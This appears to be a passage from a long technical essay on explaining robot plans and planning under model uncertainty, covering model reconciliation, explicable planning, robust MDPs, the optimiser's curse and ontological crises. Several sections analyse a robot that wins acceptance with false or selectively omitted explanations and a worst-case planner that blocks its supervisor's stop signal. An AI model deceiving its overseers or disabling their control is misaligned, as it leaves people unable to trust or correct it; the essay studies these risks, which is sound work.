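In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation - An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), 22 students played the robot in a search-and-rescue task. Each explained 12 routes through a damaged building to a teammate with an outdated map by marking corrections on that map. Twelve students had to show that each route was possible and was the best one, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced minimal explanations. The students agreed that the corrections were necessary but were less sure that corrections alone were enough. Many added written notes, and some compared the route's cost with that of alternatives.

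In the second study, 27 people took the commander's role and judged whether each of the robot's routes was the best or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. People who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, because when people saw a minimal explanation or a full list of differences, the right answer was always that the route was the best. Someone who just trusted the robot would have scored perfectly. But a third kind of explanation corrected only the actions in the robot's plan, and on some maps those corrections did not prove that the route was the best. People usually recognised those cases, which suggests that they were reasoning from the corrections.

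### Choosing a plan that needs no explanation

The robot could also avoid the need for an explanation by taking the corridor, as the supervisor expects. Researchers call such a plan *explicable*. Taking the corridor lowers the robot's expected utility by only 1 at p = 0.2, but the loss would be 5.5 if the floor were wet half the time.

*Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) has the planner minimise a plan's cost plus a weighted penalty for departing from what a person expects. Because the planner may not know the person's model, people label each action in example plans with the task it seems to serve, or leave it blank if it makes no sense to them. A program learns to predict these labels, so the planner can prefer plans with few predicted blanks.

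One test of explicable planning used a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the others. The least-effort plan sometimes left a heavy block in place and moved two light ones, which seemed wasteful to observers. Thirteen people watched videos of eight tasks, each with a least-effort plan and an explicable one. They found a purpose for 78% of the actions in the least-effort plans and 97% in the explicable ones. They rated the least-effort plans 6.9 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the explicable plans 9.7. In separate simulations with a rover, the explicable plans took up to 12% more steps.

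The cost can be much higher when the person's model is badly out of date. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, report these averages from the game with the 27 commanders:

| Robot's plan | Corrections to explain it | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Best in the robot's model | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best in the commander's model | none | 16 |

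The averages come from different sets of cases, so the comparison is rough. People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. The paper attributes this to a game that rewarded caution and to the difficulty of finding the best route by eye.

The planner chooses between these plans by minimising the number of corrections plus α times the plan's extra cost. For the parcel robot, the detour needs one correction and has no extra cost, so it scores 1. The corridor needs no correction but has an extra cost of 1 unit, so it scores α. The robot takes the detour and explains it if α is above 1, and takes the corridor without explaining anything if α is below 1. If it takes the corridor, the supervisor still believes that the floor is dry, and she may carry a parcel down the corridor herself.

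### When the planner doesn't know what she believes

A robot that sees its supervisor frown at the detour may not know which of her beliefs is wrong. Suppose she has just one of these three:

| False belief | Corridor in her model | Detour in her model | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | 9 | 7 | It is wet a fifth of the time |
| Wet floors don't break parcels | 9 | 7 | They break half of them |
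| The detour is five legs long | 6 | 5 | It is three legs long |

Sarath Sreedharan and colleagues studied this kind of case in 2018, using explanations that must work for every model the person might have. Here such an explanation needs all three corrections, although any one supervisor needs only one. It never has to be longer than a list of every point where the planner's model differs from at least one of the candidate models.

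Combining the minimal explanations for the separate candidates can fail, because a correction meant for one candidate can undo the explanation for another, as happened with Fetch's torso. Combining monotonic explanations avoids this, since adding more true information can't invalidate them.

The robot could shorten the explanation by first asking her how long she thinks the detour is. It would then know whether to correct that figure or talk about the floor. Chakraborti and colleagues also suggest assigning probabilities to the candidate models and refining them through dialogue. If the robot were 90% sure that she believed the floor to be dry, it could start by correcting that belief and add the other corrections only if she was still puzzled.

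*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats her question as a constraint on the planning problem, so it relies less on guessing her beliefs. If she asks "Why not the corridor?", the planner finds the best plan that uses the corridor and compares it with its original plan. She learns that the robot's model gives a 10% chance of breakage there, and can work out for herself which of her beliefs this contradicts.

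### Fitting symbols afterwards

So far the planner and the supervisor have shared a vocabulary, but a planner might predict the world with a neural network or simulator whose internal states mean nothing to her. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) build explanations for such a planner from the supervisor's own concepts. She lists the concepts she thinks matter and gives examples of each, and a program learns from the examples to recognise those concepts in the planner's internal states.

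The user then proposes an alternative plan, and the system explains why it would fail or cost more. In the paper's version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to get past a skull to reach a key. The planner jumps over the skull, and the user asks why it doesn't walk left. The system explains that moving left requires no skull to be on the left. If she proposes attacking the skull instead, the system explains that an attack next to a skull costs at least 500, while the planner's whole plan costs 20.

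To find a missing requirement, the system lists the concepts that are false in the state where the action fails. It then samples similar states where the action succeeds and removes any concept that is false in one of them. Suppose the parcel robot can't enter the goods lift in a state where two of the supervisor's concepts, "lift lit" and "arm folded", are false. If the robot can enter an unlit lift in one of the sampled states, lighting is not the reason. If its arm is folded in every sampled state where it gets in, the system reports that the robot has to fold its arm. If no concept remains on the list, the system reports that the supervisor's vocabulary can't explain the failure.

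A concept may survive by coincidence, so Sreedharan and colleagues attach a confidence to each explanation and withhold those below a threshold. This confidence depends partly on how often the concept holds across all states, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the robot's arm is folded in half of all states, and the system starts with a 50% probability that folding is required. If the arm is folded in all five independent samples of the robot entering the lift, that probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.5⁵), or 97%. If the arm were folded in 95% of all states, the same samples would raise it to only 56%.

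These explanations describe only situations close to the plan and the proposed alternative, so the supervisor shouldn't rely on them elsewhere. They also don't describe how the planner chose, since it never used her concepts. Langley, who rejects plausible stories composed after the fact, might object to them for that reason. But the system tests its statements against the planner's own model, and a made-up story would soon fail those tests.

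### What would have to change

A supervisor who understands why the robot takes the detour may still want it to take the corridor, and correcting her beliefs doesn't help her with that. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) describes how to find the smallest change to the planning problem that would produce the kind of plan the user wants. The change can be to the starting state, the actions or the goal.

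In their example, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher and coffee to a coffee shop. The truck and the goods are at the depot, but the driver is at the coffee shop and can't walk anywhere, so no plan exists. Changing only the driver's starting point to the depot makes the deliveries possible. This is an *existential* scenario, because at least one valid plan then does what the user wants. In a *universal* scenario, every valid plan does. If the user wants the truck to end up back at the depot, she can add that to the goal, so that every valid plan returns it there. Gigante and colleagues show that finding either kind of scenario is often about as hard as finding a plan.

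Both definitions are about which plans are valid, not which is best, so they don't quite fit an expected-utility planner. The corridor is already a valid plan for the parcel robot, so the existential scenario for "take the corridor" is the unchanged problem. A universal scenario could close the detour, which would make the robot take the corridor without making the corridor any safer. The supervisor needs a third kind of answer, the smallest change that would make the corridor the *best* plan, such as drying the floor until p is below 0.133.

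*Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) combines this kind of answer with model reconciliation. The planner first corrects the person's model, then lists changes that would make her expected plan the best one. The parcel robot would say, "The floor is wet a fifth of the time. If you keep it dry, I'll take the corridor." In a study with 90 people, Caglar compared the combined answer to corrections alone and to suggested changes alone. The three groups' ratings differed significantly only on how clear the answers were and how easy they were to act on.

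### Explanations that win acceptance by misleading

Model reconciliation aims for a short explanation that makes the person accept the plan. If corrections didn't have to match the planner's own model, the best explanation would often be a lie. The parcel robot could falsely say that the corridor is closed. That one statement would persuade the supervisor whichever of the three false beliefs she had, while an honest explanation would need three statements. The less the planner knows about her model, the more it could shorten its explanation by lying.

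Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge this in their original paper. Their search allows only corrections that agree with the planner's model. They note that relaxing this rule would let the planner deceive people, which raises serious ethical concerns. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get her to eat healthily.

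Public opinion may not do much to deter false explanations. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people to imagine a search-and-rescue team in which one member takes a winding route because rubble blocks several passages. Falsely telling a puzzled teammate that one particular door is blocked would be quicker than giving the full explanation. People leaned towards accepting this lie, and about 60% approved when the teammate was a robot. If the teammate would later find out, people leaned towards accepting the lie only when the teammate was a robot. They were even more tolerant of a true explanation in terms that the speaker had not used in planning, as when symbols are fitted afterwards. Only 15% objected to this between human teammates.

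The survey described the lie as serving the team, which probably made it more acceptable. People who would tell a teammate a white lie in an emergency also might not want a machine they supervise to tell them one.

A planner can follow the rule against false statements and still mislead by omission. Chakraborti and colleagues defend omissions by pointing out that doctors tell patients less than they tell colleagues. But suppose the fixed-goal parcel robot can't block the stop signal and takes the basement route, where the signal doesn't reach. The supervisor wrongly believes that her signal works in the basement and that the route is four legs long, when it is two. In her model, with a 30% chance of a stop, the basement is worth 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and the detour 4.9.

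Either correction alone would make the basement look best. If she learns that the route has two legs, its value rises to 5.6, and if she learns that the signal doesn't reach it, the value rises to 6. Both explanations are true, minimal and monotonic, so the method ranks them equally, but only the second tells her that she can't stop the robot. As Chakraborti and colleagues point out, the search can penalize some corrections more than others. A designer could set the penalty to zero for corrections about the supervisor's control, so that including them doesn't count against an explanation.

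The planner's model may also be the one that needs correcting. Suppose the robot takes the corridor because its model wrongly treats the floor as almost certainly dry, but the supervisor has just seen water there. Model reconciliation would replace her true belief with the robot's false one. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by letting her dispute the explanation and change the robot's model instead.

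## A planner that knows its probabilities only within bounds

Suppose a robot takes a wet corridor because its model sets p, the probability that the floor is wet, at 0.05. The model is correct except for that number. A more careful designer might admit that she doesn't know p. If the cleaning records show only that the floor is wet between 5% and 30% of the time, the robot has a different causal model for each value of p in that range, and taking the corridor has no single expected utility.

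### How an error in the model becomes an error in the choice

The corridor is worth 9 − 15p, so an error of 0.1 in p changes its estimated value by 1.5. The error changes the robot's choice only if the estimate and the true probability lie on opposite sides of 0.133, where the two routes tie. Suppose p is actually 0.2, so the corridor is worth 6 and the detour is worth 7. A robot that estimates p at 0.3 still takes the detour, but one that estimates it at 0.1 values the corridor at 7.5 and takes the worse route.

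The general version of this calculation is the *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two Markov decision processes with the same states and actions, and with rewards between 0 and 1. One is the real world and the other is the planner's model. Let ε_R be the largest error in the expected reward of a single step. Let ε_T be the largest total error in the probabilities of the next state, adding up the differences for all states. (If the model moves 1% of the probability from one state to another, ε_T is 0.02, because one probability is 0.01 too low and the other 0.01 too high.) Then for every policy and every starting state, the true value V and the model's value V̂ satisfy

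$$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that contribute much to the total reward. An error in the rewards affects that total once per step, so its effect grows in proportion to the horizon. An error in the transition probabilities can put the planner in the wrong state, which also affects every later step, so its effect grows with the square of the horizon.

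Lobel and Parr show that the bound is far too pessimistic for long plans. At every step, it adds another 1% of the probability to the part that the model gets wrong, even after that part has reached 100%. They instead track the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. At least 1 − ε_T/2 of that share remains after each step, which gives a smaller bound. The table uses the versions of these bounds for a fixed number of steps without discounting, with ε_T = 0.02 and no error in the rewards.

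| Steps | Largest possible value | Original bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

So a model that is 99% right about every step can be almost useless for predicting the value of a thousand-step plan. Nobody can improve on the new bound without further information, because a simple pair of models reaches it. In one, the planner stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the other, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from the objective planners use to learn their models, not from a tighter analysis.

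The lemma compares the value of one policy in two models, but a planner also uses its model to choose the policy. Choosing with the wrong model loses at most twice the bound, because the planner may underrate the best policy and overrate the one it chooses, each by up to the bound. The parcel robot can make only one of these errors at a time, because its model gives the detour's exact value.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

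Choosing the option with the highest estimate also tends to overstate its value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the estimates are right on average. If ten options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.54. With three options it averages 0.85. If the parcel robot had ten routes all worth 7, estimated with the same errors, it would on average report that its chosen route was worth 8.54.

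Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the average disappointment, meaning the chosen option's estimated value minus its true value, is never negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Estimate minus true value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. The best option's estimate is right on average, so the chosen option's estimate is right or too high on average.

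The curse is weaker when the options differ clearly. With three options whose true values are one standard error apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler's original paper put the average disappointment in this case at 0.22, but their correction (2007) raised it to 0.54 after a reader found a mistake in the simulation. Shared errors also weaken the curse. If the robot compares several routes through the same corridor, a wrong value of p raises or lowers all their estimates together, so it doesn't make one route look better than the others.

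None of this makes the choice itself bad. When ten routes are equally good, the robot loses nothing by taking the one with the highest estimate. But its forecast for that route is too high, and so is the estimated advantage over the other routes. A supervisor who checks the robot's forecasts against results will find that the results fall short, even though an unbiased method produced every number in its explanation.

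Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior belief about what such options are usually worth. Suppose plans in some domain have values that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 becomes 1, while an estimate of 3 with a standard error of 2 becomes only 0.6. The planner now prefers the first plan, though the second had the higher raw estimate. If the prior is right, the chosen plan's value no longer falls short of its corrected estimate on average. Ben-Haim objects that the designer needs a source for the prior.

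### Choosing by the worst allowed model

A designer who can defend a range for p but not a probability for each value in it can use a *robust Markov decision process*. This replaces the table of transition probabilities with a set 𝒫 of allowed tables. The planner looks for the policy π whose value R is highest in whichever allowed model is worst for it:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;R(\pi,P)$$

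*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) credits the framework to two 2005 publications, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to 1973.

For the parcel robot, p can lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.3. The corridor is worth 8.25 if p is 0.05 and 4.5 if p is 0.3, while the detour is worth 7 whatever p is. Under the worst-case rule, the robot takes the detour because 7 is higher than the corridor's lowest value of 4.5.

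Averaging also favors the detour here. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average of p is 0.175 and the corridor is worth 6.375. But a robot that gave 80% probability to p = 0.05 and 20% to p = 0.3 would have an average of 0.1, value the corridor at 7.5 and take it. Under the worst-case rule, the robot would still take the detour, because that rule doesn't depend on how likely each value is.

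The benefit is that the planner's forecast is rarely too high. If the designer builds the set from data so that it contains the true model 95% of the time, the chosen plan's true expected value will be no lower than its worst-case value at least 95% of the time. This is nearly the reverse of the optimiser's curse, in which the chosen plan tends to do worse than forecast.

### The assumption of independence

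The parcel robot can find the worst case by checking both ends of a range. In a problem with hundreds of states, the planner needs some way to divide the work, and most methods assume *rectangularity*. This means that the worst transition probabilities in one state don't depend on those in any other. The name comes from geometry: if x can lie anywhere between two limits and y anywhere between two others, whatever x is, the allowed points fill a rectangle. In the strictest version the probabilities also vary independently for each action, and the planner can work backwards with the equation

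$$v(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

Here 𝒫_{s,a} is the set of allowed probabilities for action *a* in state *s*. For each action, the planner finds the allowed probabilities that give the lowest expected utility, then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest. It can do this one state at a time because the probabilities it assumes in one state don't limit those it may assume in the next.

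But states often share the same unknown probability. Suppose the corridor route leads back past a second corridor, where the robot earns 12 for mopping the floor if it is wet. The same cleaner washes both floors equally often, so both have the same p. The trip is then worth 9 − 15p + 12p = 9 − 3p, which is at least 8.1 for every allowed p and always beats the detour. A planner that treats the two probabilities as independent assumes the worst value for each. It sets p at 0.3 in the first corridor, where wet floors break parcels, and at 0.05 in the second, where wet floors earn it a reward. It therefore values the trip at 4.5 + 0.6 = 5.1 and takes the detour.

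Without the assumption, even working out the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every such problem in a reasonable time. Grand-Clément presents a proof of this, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues. The proof uses a planner that has no choices and earns a reward only in its home state. The worst allowed model keeps it away from home for as long as possible. The longest possible absence is a tour that visits every other state once before returning, and deciding whether a given network has such a tour is a well-known NP-hard problem.

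The best action in a state can also depend on where the planner might have started, even after it knows where it did start. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single unknown probability matters in two states, and a value that is bad in one is good in the other. If the planner is certain to start in the second state, it should always take the safe action there, but if it had an equal chance of starting in either, it should toss a coin to choose its action in the second state. Grand-Clément proves that if a set of possible probabilities is closed and convex (containing every mixture of its members) but not rectangular, then for some choice of rewards and discount factor, no single policy is best for every probability distribution over starting states. A planner that always starts in a known state avoids this problem, because it can follow a separate plan for each starting state.

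Whether the set of models is convex also matters. In another of his examples, one of two actions leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and the other to a state that gives none, after which the planner returns to the start. The planner doesn't know which action leads to the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, tossing a coin every time is worth 2.37, while tossing it once and remembering where the chosen action led is worth 4.29. But if the set also contains the model in which each action leads to the rewarding state half the time, no policy does better in the worst case than tossing a coin every time, so considering more models can give a planner less reason to learn.

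Recent work has found exceptions to the general hardness result. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the result doesn't apply to some sets that limit the errors in all states jointly. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) considers planners that maximize their average reward over an endless run. It shows that, even without the independence assumption, an online learning algorithm whose total shortfall from the best policy grows more slowly than time can be turned into an optimal robust policy. This makes sense for the parcel robot. If it made the trip every day, it would learn how often the floor is wet and could stop guarding against the other values.

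### Is the worst case too cautious?

Ou and Bi's (2024) review, *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describes rectangular models as tractable but notoriously conservative. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) adds that the resulting policies collect little reward when the model's errors are small. The mopping example shows how much of this caution can come from assuming independence. The rest comes from the worst-case rule, and there are several ways to soften it.

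One is to minimise regret, the difference between what a plan earns in a model and what the best plan for that model would earn. At p = 0.3 the corridor's regret is 2.5, and at p = 0.05 the detour's is 1.25, so the robot takes the detour because its largest regret is smaller. The rules disagree when the detour gets longer:

| Legs in the detour | Detour's value | Worst case | Average over the range | Smallest regret |
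|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | detour | detour | detour |
| 4 | 6 | detour | corridor | corridor |
| 5 | 5 | detour | corridor | corridor |
| 6 | 4 | corridor | corridor | corridor |

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) recommends this rule for fields such as medicine, where regulators have to examine a policy before anyone uses it. Like the worst-case rule, it needs a set of models but no probabilities for them.

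A designer who does have probabilities can set the degree of caution directly. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes a planner that maximises the value it can achieve with probability 1 − δ. This value is the worst case at δ = 0 and the median at δ = 0.5, and a common choice is δ = 0.05. If all values of p in the range are equally likely, the corridor achieves 4.69 at δ = 0.05, so the robot takes the detour. A third of the range lies below 0.133, so the robot would take the corridor only if δ were above two thirds. Finding the best policy under this rule is NP-hard, and planners usually approximate it with a robust Markov decision process.

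Ben-Haim suggests asking how wrong the model can be before a plan's value falls below an acceptable minimum. Which plan is more robust depends on that minimum. If the supervisor needs a value of at least 5, the detour is always acceptable, while the corridor is acceptable only up to p = 0.267. If she needs at least 8, the detour is never acceptable, but the corridor may be.

I think the criticism that the worst-case rule is too cautious is fair when the designer chooses the range of probabilities carelessly, but weaker as an objection to the rule itself. If she allows p to be anything from 0 to 1, the robot would take a fifteen-leg detour to avoid a corridor that is nearly always dry, because the detour is worth −5 and the corridor is worth −6 at p = 1. If she can narrow the range to 0.05–0.12, the robot takes the corridor under the same rule.

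Caution about probabilities also doesn't make the planner controllable, and can make it less controllable. Suppose the fixed-goal robot knows only that its supervisor stops between 2% and 20% of runs. Blocking her signal is worth 6, as before. Leaving it alone is worth 6.23 if she stops 11% of runs, the middle of the range, but 5.6 if she stops 20%. A robot that averages over the range leaves the signal alone, but one that plans for the worst case blocks it, because its goal function scores lowest when she stops it most often.

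### Reasons that hold in some models and fail in others

The explanation "I took the detour because the corridor is worth less" is true if the probability p of a wet floor is 0.3, but false if p is 0.05. A robot that knows only the range of p can't honestly give this reason without qualification. It can give the probability at which its choice changes: "The floor may be wet up to 30% of the time. The corridor is better only if the floor is wet less than 13.3% of the time."

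The threshold is the same for every supervisor, whichever p is right. A supervisor can also use it to judge which fact is worth finding out. If she knows the cleaner comes one day in ten, she can see that the detour is a mistake and send the robot down the corridor. If she knows only that the figure is between 15% and 25%, she needn't investigate further, because the detour is best throughout that range.

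The explanation also has to include the decision rule. If she tells the worst-case robot that her best guess is 10%, it will still take the detour as long as its upper limit is 30%. To change its choice, she has to lower that limit to 13.3% or less.

With two unknowns, a single threshold isn't enough. Let b be the chance that a wet floor breaks the parcel, which has been 0.5 until now. The corridor is worth 9 − 30pb, so the routes tie when pb is 1/15. If p is 0.2 and b is 0.5, lowering only p to 0.15 or only b to 0.4 doesn't change the choice, but lowering both does. A robot that reported a separate threshold for each number would not reveal this. It could plot the whole boundary as a curve, but with ten unknowns a plot wouldn't help, and the robot would have to report the combination of small changes most likely to flip the choice.

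Worst-case numbers can also mislead when the planner assumes independence. The robot in the mopping example would explain that the corridor trip is worth 5.1, but no p in the range produces that value. One part of the calculation assumes that the cleaner leaves the floor wet 30% of the time, and another part assumes 5%. If the explanation added that the robot treated the two floors as unrelated, the supervisor would see what to correct.

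Under the weaker form of rectangularity, in which the probabilities vary independently between states but not between actions, the best policy may have to choose some actions at random. Grand-Clément points out that this leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, and asks how one would explain that to the people who use the policy. The robot can explain why it chose at random, since any predictable choice does worse in some allowed model, but it can't give a reason for the particular action that was drawn.

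### When no allowed model is right

Every guarantee so far requires the set to contain the true model. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) calls a model class *misspecified* when the true process lies outside it and no model in the class comes arbitrarily close. The robot that assigned zero probability to its supervisor minding the shortcut had a misspecified model class, so it stopped deferring to her.

More data may not help. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) studies a learner with two models of a repeated choice, both of which may be false. Each time, the learner picks a model at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and takes the action that is best under that model. The paper classifies how the learner's beliefs can behave in the long run. They may settle on one of the models, or they may keep shifting, so that the learner goes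 on changing its behaviour however much it observes.

Something similar could happen to the parcel robot. Suppose it considers only p = 0.05 and p = 0.3, and can see from the junction whether the floor is wet, but the cleaner actually washes the corridor whenever the robot leaves tracks there. When the robot uses the corridor, it soon sees wet floors, settles on p = 0.3 and switches to the detour. The tracks then stop, the floor stays dry, and the robot returns to p = 0.05. Widening the range wouldn't fix this, because the model has no arrow from the robot's route to the floor. The threshold of 13.3% would still be calculated correctly, but the supervisor couldn't use it, because the chance of a wet floor depends on which route the robot has been taking.

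### Carrying a goal over to new variables

The robot could escape by adopting a better model with different variables, but its goal function refers to the old ones. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model. In the paper's example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, and the goal would then have no obvious meaning.

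One solution is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same whichever model it uses. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and the agent may manipulate a signal that only represents the world.

His own proposal is to translate. Let O₀ be the old model and O₁ the new one, each with a finite number of hidden states. A map φ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the agent scores a new state by the average utility of the old states it maps to. A second map, written φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones, although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model imitate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate back. The two models should also predict the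 same sensor readings. De Blanc chooses the maps that minimise the total mismatch:

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\varphi^{-1}T_0^x\varphi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\varphi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\varphi^{-1}\big)$$

Here Tˣ holds a model's transition probabilities for action *x*, A holds its probabilities for sensor readings, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. (The formula in the paper has extra factors in the two sensor terms, which don't fit the sizes of the matrices. The version here follows his description in words.)

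He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of a simple search sends each end to the matching end and splits the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The right-hand end keeps a utility of 1 and every other position has 0, as most people would expect.

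De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for finite models, and takes too much computation for large ones. It also doesn't cover agents whose sensors or motors change, or models with time steps of different lengths. His search stopped at several different solutions. He kept the best, but an agent that stopped at a worse one would have adopted a different goal.

Another problem arises when the new model makes a distinction that the old one lacked. Suppose the parcel robot's old variable was "parcel: intact or broken", and its new model has separate variables for the box and its contents. If the robot's only sensor is a camera, it has never seen the contents, so the map that best preserves its predictions will treat any undented box as an intact parcel. The robot then earns 10 for delivering smashed glass in a perfect box. The old model's structure doesn't record that the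 designer meant the contents.

The supervisor's controls need translating too, because a penalty for blocking the stop signal, a rule that puts her instructions first, and Holtman's choice of which arrows to remove all refer to particular variables. If the new model describes the signal as a pattern of radio waves, somebody has to work out which patterns count as a stop signal.

De Blanc imagines that in practice a programmer would write the goal for one model and translate it to all the others before switching the agent on. With a symbolic planner, she can at least see the translation, because the map φ is a table of probabilities. If a row makes a new state half "intact" and half "broken", she should decide that state's utility herself. Suppose the parcel robot's new state is a dented box with unbroken glass inside. If she left the row alone, the state would get a utility that matches nobody's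 view of it, −5, which is just the average of 10 and −20.

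## Learned causal models and how accurate they must be

In the planners described so far, a designer writes the causal model, even if she leaves some of its numbers unspecified. Nobody will write every rule by hand for a building with thousands of objects, so the planner has to learn its model from data or get it from another program that does.

### Why observation alone is not enough

Suppose somebody records the corridor floor and the wet-floor sign every morning. With the percentages from the earlier example, the record looks like this:

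| | Sign up | No sign |
|---|---|---|
| Wet floor | 18% | 2% |
| Dry floor | 4% | 76% |

Two opposite causal models fit this table perfectly. In one, the floor is wet on 20% of days, and its condition determines whether the cleaner puts out the sign. In the other, the sign is up on 22% of days and causes the floor to be wet 82% of the time, while a floor without a sign is wet only 2.6% of the time. Recording more mornings can't show which model is right, because both predict the same frequencies. But their predictions differ for what would happen if somebody removed every sign. In the first model, the floor would still be wet on 20% of days, so the corridor would be worth 6 and the robot should take the detour. In the second, the floor would be wet on only 2.6% of days, so the corridor would be worth 8.6.

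Taking the sign away on 50 randomly chosen mornings would distinguish the two models, because the first predicts about ten wet floors and the second about one. In a third possible model, the cleaner's visit causes both the wet floor and the sign, as the gene caused both smoking and cancer in the earlier example. Removing signs can't distinguish this model from the first, but pouring water on the floor can, because a sign would then appear only if wet floors cause signs.

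Most people need no experiment here, because they know what the sign is for. *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2012) calls an effect *identifiable* if the causal graph and the observed frequencies together determine it. A robot that knows the arrow runs from floor to sign can work out from the table, without an experiment, that removing signs won't dry the floor. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data without the graph leave the effects of interventions undetermined, a result that *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) restates.

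Experiments can be expensive or unethical. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example that researchers can't induce stress in pregnant women to study its effect on the fetus. The parcel robot would have to break parcels to learn by experiment how often wet floors break them, and its supervisor would not want it to learn about the stop signal by blocking the signal.

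### What an adaptable agent must know

Some agents handle many different tasks without being given a causal model. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent keeps choosing well across a wide enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

In this setting, the agent makes a single decision and an observer knows its utility function. The changes are *local interventions*, which set, shift or flip a variable regardless of the other variables, and random mixtures of these. The agent knows which change has occurred. Its best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the decision must not influence any variable that affects utility. The parcel robot meets this last condition if the payoff depends directly on the route and the floor. The corridor is then worth 9 on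 a dry floor and an average of −6 on a wet one, and the detour is always worth 7.

The proof uses the agent's choices as measurements. Suppose the observer covers the robot's camera and tells it that somebody has either removed the sign, with probability q, or dried the floor, with probability 1 − q. Let w be the probability that the floor is wet after somebody removes the sign. The floor is then wet with probability qw. The robot takes the corridor when q is small and switches to the detour when qw reaches 2/15, where the two routes have equal expected utility. If it switches at q = 2/3, then w must be 0.2.

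The observer repeats the test with "put up a sign" in place of "removed the sign". If the robot again switches at 2/3, the sign has no effect on the floor. If signs did make floors wet, the robot would switch at about 0.16. The observer works back from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, then to the causes of those, and so recovers the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences utility, including variables the robot never sees. The theorem covers *almost all* decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the payoff but not its average, and so never changes the best choice.

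Real agents are rarely optimal. If the robot's regret, its shortfall from the best policy, can be as high as 0.5, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.5 and q = 0.83, and the observer can place w only between 0.16 and 0.27. A regret of at most 0.05 narrows the range for w to between 0.195 and 0.205. Richens and Everitt prove that when the regret is small, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to it. The recovered graph can lack weak causal links, but it contains no false ones. They also simulated 1,000 random environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables and found that even agents with fairly high regret revealed the causal structure much more accurately than guessing would.

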